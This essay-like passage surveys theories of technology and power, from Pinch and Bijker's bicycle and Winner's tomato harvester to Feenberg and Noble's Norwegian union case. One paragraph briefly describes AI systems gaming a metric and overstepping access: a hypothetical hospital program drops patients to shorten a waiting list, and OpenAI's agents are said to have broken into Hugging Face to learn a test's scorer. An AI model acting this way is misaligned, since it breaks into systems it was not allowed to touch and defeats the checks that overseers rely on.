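Pinch and Bijker's main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s the pedals of a fast bicycle turned the front wheel directly, so one turn took the rider as far as the wheel's circumference, about 13 feet for a 50-inch wheel. A bigger wheel was faster, but it put the rider high above the road, and he could easily pitch over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed showing that they could manage it, while many women and older men considered it unsafe. Pinch and Bijker called this difference in views interpretative flexibility, and argued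 that designers worked on different problems depending on whose view they took.

A chain let a smaller wheel go as far. If the front sprocket has twice as many teeth as the back one, a 25-inch wheel covers the same 13 feet for each turn of the pedals. In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop patented an air-filled tyre, which reduced vibration. Racing cyclists had not been worried about vibration and found the tyre ridiculous until riders who used it began to win. They then accepted it as a solution to a different problem, speed. Pinch and Bijker used "closure" for the point at which such disputes end and people take a design for granted.

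The tyre also shows what interpretation cannot do. Cyclists could decide that speed mattered more than appearance, but not which tyre was faster.

Winner replied to this school in 1993, in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He objected that researchers who study the groups involved in a design can overlook people who never had a say, and that they lose interest once the design has settled, which is when it starts to change people's lives. He had given a good example of both problems in 1980. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, and bred tougher tomatoes to survive it, without involving farm workers in the research. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

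Pinch and Bijker's study does include some outsiders, such as women who could not ride the high bicycle and people who threw stones at cyclists. Winner's objection applies better to the machine tools, because Parsons and the engineers at General Electric kept their projects from the unions. A history of the arguments among the designers would therefore hardly mention the machinists.

### A misleading word and a misunderstood machine

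The American historian Leo Marx, no relation to Karl, thought the word "technology" helped to hide people. In "Technology: The Emergence of a Hazardous Concept" (1997), he argued that it acquired its present meaning only when large systems such as railways made older words inadequate. Besides locomotives, a railway needed investors, engineers, trained staff, land and a company to run it. People could use "technology" to refer to all of this without mentioning any particular part, and they began to make the word the subject of sentences, as though technology could act. Leo Marx borrowed from Lukács the idea that relations between people can falsely appear to be a thing.

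One can test his argument by replacing "technology" with something more specific. "Technology put machinists out of work" might become "Hamilton Standard halved its production staff after installing automatic machines", and a reader can then ask who at Hamilton Standard decided that. But the test doesn't always reveal someone who decided. In the trade of weaver-owned mills, "technology made the looms run faster" becomes "each mill sped up because the others did", which still leaves nobody in charge. The fear is also older than the modern meaning of the word, since Mary Shelley and Samuel Butler described it without calling anything "technology".

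In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon complained that people treat a machine either merely as a useful thing or as a robot with hostile intentions. He thought both attitudes came from ignorance of how machines work and of the human thought that went into them. He agreed with Karl Marx that workers who do not own their machines are alienated, but denied that ownership was the whole explanation. In his view, a mill owner who knows his looms only through his accounts is alienated from them too. Simondon wanted people to learn about machines as they learn about literature, and compared the ideal operator to the conductor of an orchestra.

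He also thought that engineers overrated full automation, and that a better machine leaves room to respond to information from outside. The speed dial on a numerically controlled tool, for example, let the operator correct for a worn cutter or a rough casting. When managers locked the dial, they made the machine more automatic but less useful.

Understanding alone would not have helped the operators at the Torrin Company, though. They could already read the tapes but weren't allowed to change them. Simondon's remedy suits a person who fears a machine because it is mysterious better than one who understands it well but has to obey its program.

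### Whether people who fear AI really fear capitalism

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that some owners were frightened of themselves. He took up Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and keeps improving itself until it would cover the whole world with strawberry fields (opening reprinted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses*, 2022). Chiang observed that technology companies already pursued growth in this way, without regard to the damage. He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, 2017).

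Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, developed the idea into a theory. They argue that an oil well remains capital only while somebody keeps extracting oil from it at a profit. A chief executive who tried to stop would lose his job. The machine therefore seems to have a will that belongs to nobody in particular, though executives and shareholders carry it out. Blix and Glimmer also argue that when people read a sentence, they can't help imagining somebody who meant it, even if a program produced it. Readers combine this imaginary author with the drive for profit they already know, and so imagine a talking machine that can never have enough.

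Blix and Glimmer's favourite illustration is a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paper clips because its makers told it only to produce them. They think the story describes production for unlimited profit, with the blame placed on the tool. They also expect people's fears to depend on their class. A billionaire who warns that AI will destroy humanity doesn't worry about losing his wages to it, but the film and television writers who struck in 2023 wanted to stop studios from replacing them with AI, and won limits on its use.

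This explains a good deal about why such stories appeal to people now, but the theory does not really bring the people who decide back into view. If any executive who refuses to seek profit loses his position, naming him achieves little, and Blix and Glimmer end up close to the system claim that nobody directs the whole. Noble, by contrast, could ask General Electric's managers why they had made one choice rather than another.

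The theory also has trouble with its own examples. Blix and Glimmer compare the extraction of oil to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. But the apprentice isn't selling the water, and the story is much older than industrial capitalism. The Greek writer Lucian told a version in the second century, in which a servant floods the house by following an order too well.

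The origin of a fear also doesn't show whether the danger is real. Suppose a public hospital with no shareholders tells a program to shorten its waiting list. The program could remove patients who miss one telephone call. The staff wanted to treat people sooner but measured the length of the list, and they would have made the same mistake under any owner. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 to find out how a test's scorer worked, and a government laboratory could have set the same test.

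Ownership still affects how much such mistakes matter. A company racing its competitors has a reason to test less and release sooner, and its owners can keep the gains while other people suffer the damage. Blix and Glimmer's theory is most convincing about that pressure. Removing it would require changing who bears the damage or how firms compete. Even then, the hospital would need a better measure and someone with the authority to stop the program.

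### Boilers, terminals and a shop steward for data

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg tried to keep his teacher Marcuse's insight about particular machines without condemning technical reason as a whole. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) and earlier books, he argued that engineering principles usually leave several workable designs, and that powerful people choose among them according to their interests. Once engineers write the choice into standards and training, it looks purely technical. Feenberg called an interest built into a design this way a "technical code". He thought Habermas was right to call technocracy an ideology but wrong to leave technology itself out of the argument, as though only talk about machines could be biased.

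Feenberg argued that since people had put these interests into the designs, other people could put in different ones. He gave the example of boilers on American steamboats, whose explosions killed or injured thousands in the early nineteenth century. Owners resisted safer boilers because they cost more. A law of 1838 achieved little, but in 1852 Congress required tests and inspections, and explosions became much rarer. Engineers now count safety as part of what a boiler is, and nobody calculates how much money less safe boilers would save.

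Users can also change a technology without a law. In the early 1980s the French telephone administration began giving households small terminals, called Minitels, mainly for looking up information. People discovered that they could also use them to message one another, often anonymously and often to flirt, and the system became popular for a purpose its planners had not intended.

These examples refute the view that a design is beyond politics once engineers have settled it. They prove less about technologies that several countries compete to develop. American steamboat owners couldn't avoid Congress's rules by moving to another country's rivers, and French users who wanted to chat posed no military threat. Feenberg's approach also depends on people having the power to insist on a change. The operators at Torrin knew enough to write programs, but their supervisors could refuse to let them.

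Noble found that workers had more power at the state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. It had about as many employees as General Electric's works at Lynn and used the same types of computer-controlled machine tools. At Lynn, managers often locked the controls, and only supervisors and programmers could edit a program. At Kongsberg, all the operators learned programming and routinely changed programs to suit themselves. A programmer there told Noble he didn't mind, because the operator had to make the part and knew best.

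Noble attributed the difference mainly to a strong union, helped by laws that gave unions a right to information, rather than to state ownership. The machines could hardly have caused it either. In 1971 the Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the Norwegian Computing Center to study new systems on its behalf. The union later created the post of data shop steward to examine each system that managers wanted to introduce. The steward looked for features that would let managers measure an individual's performance, and according to Noble he always found some. The union assigned another man to watch the steward in case he became too attached to the technology or to the managers.
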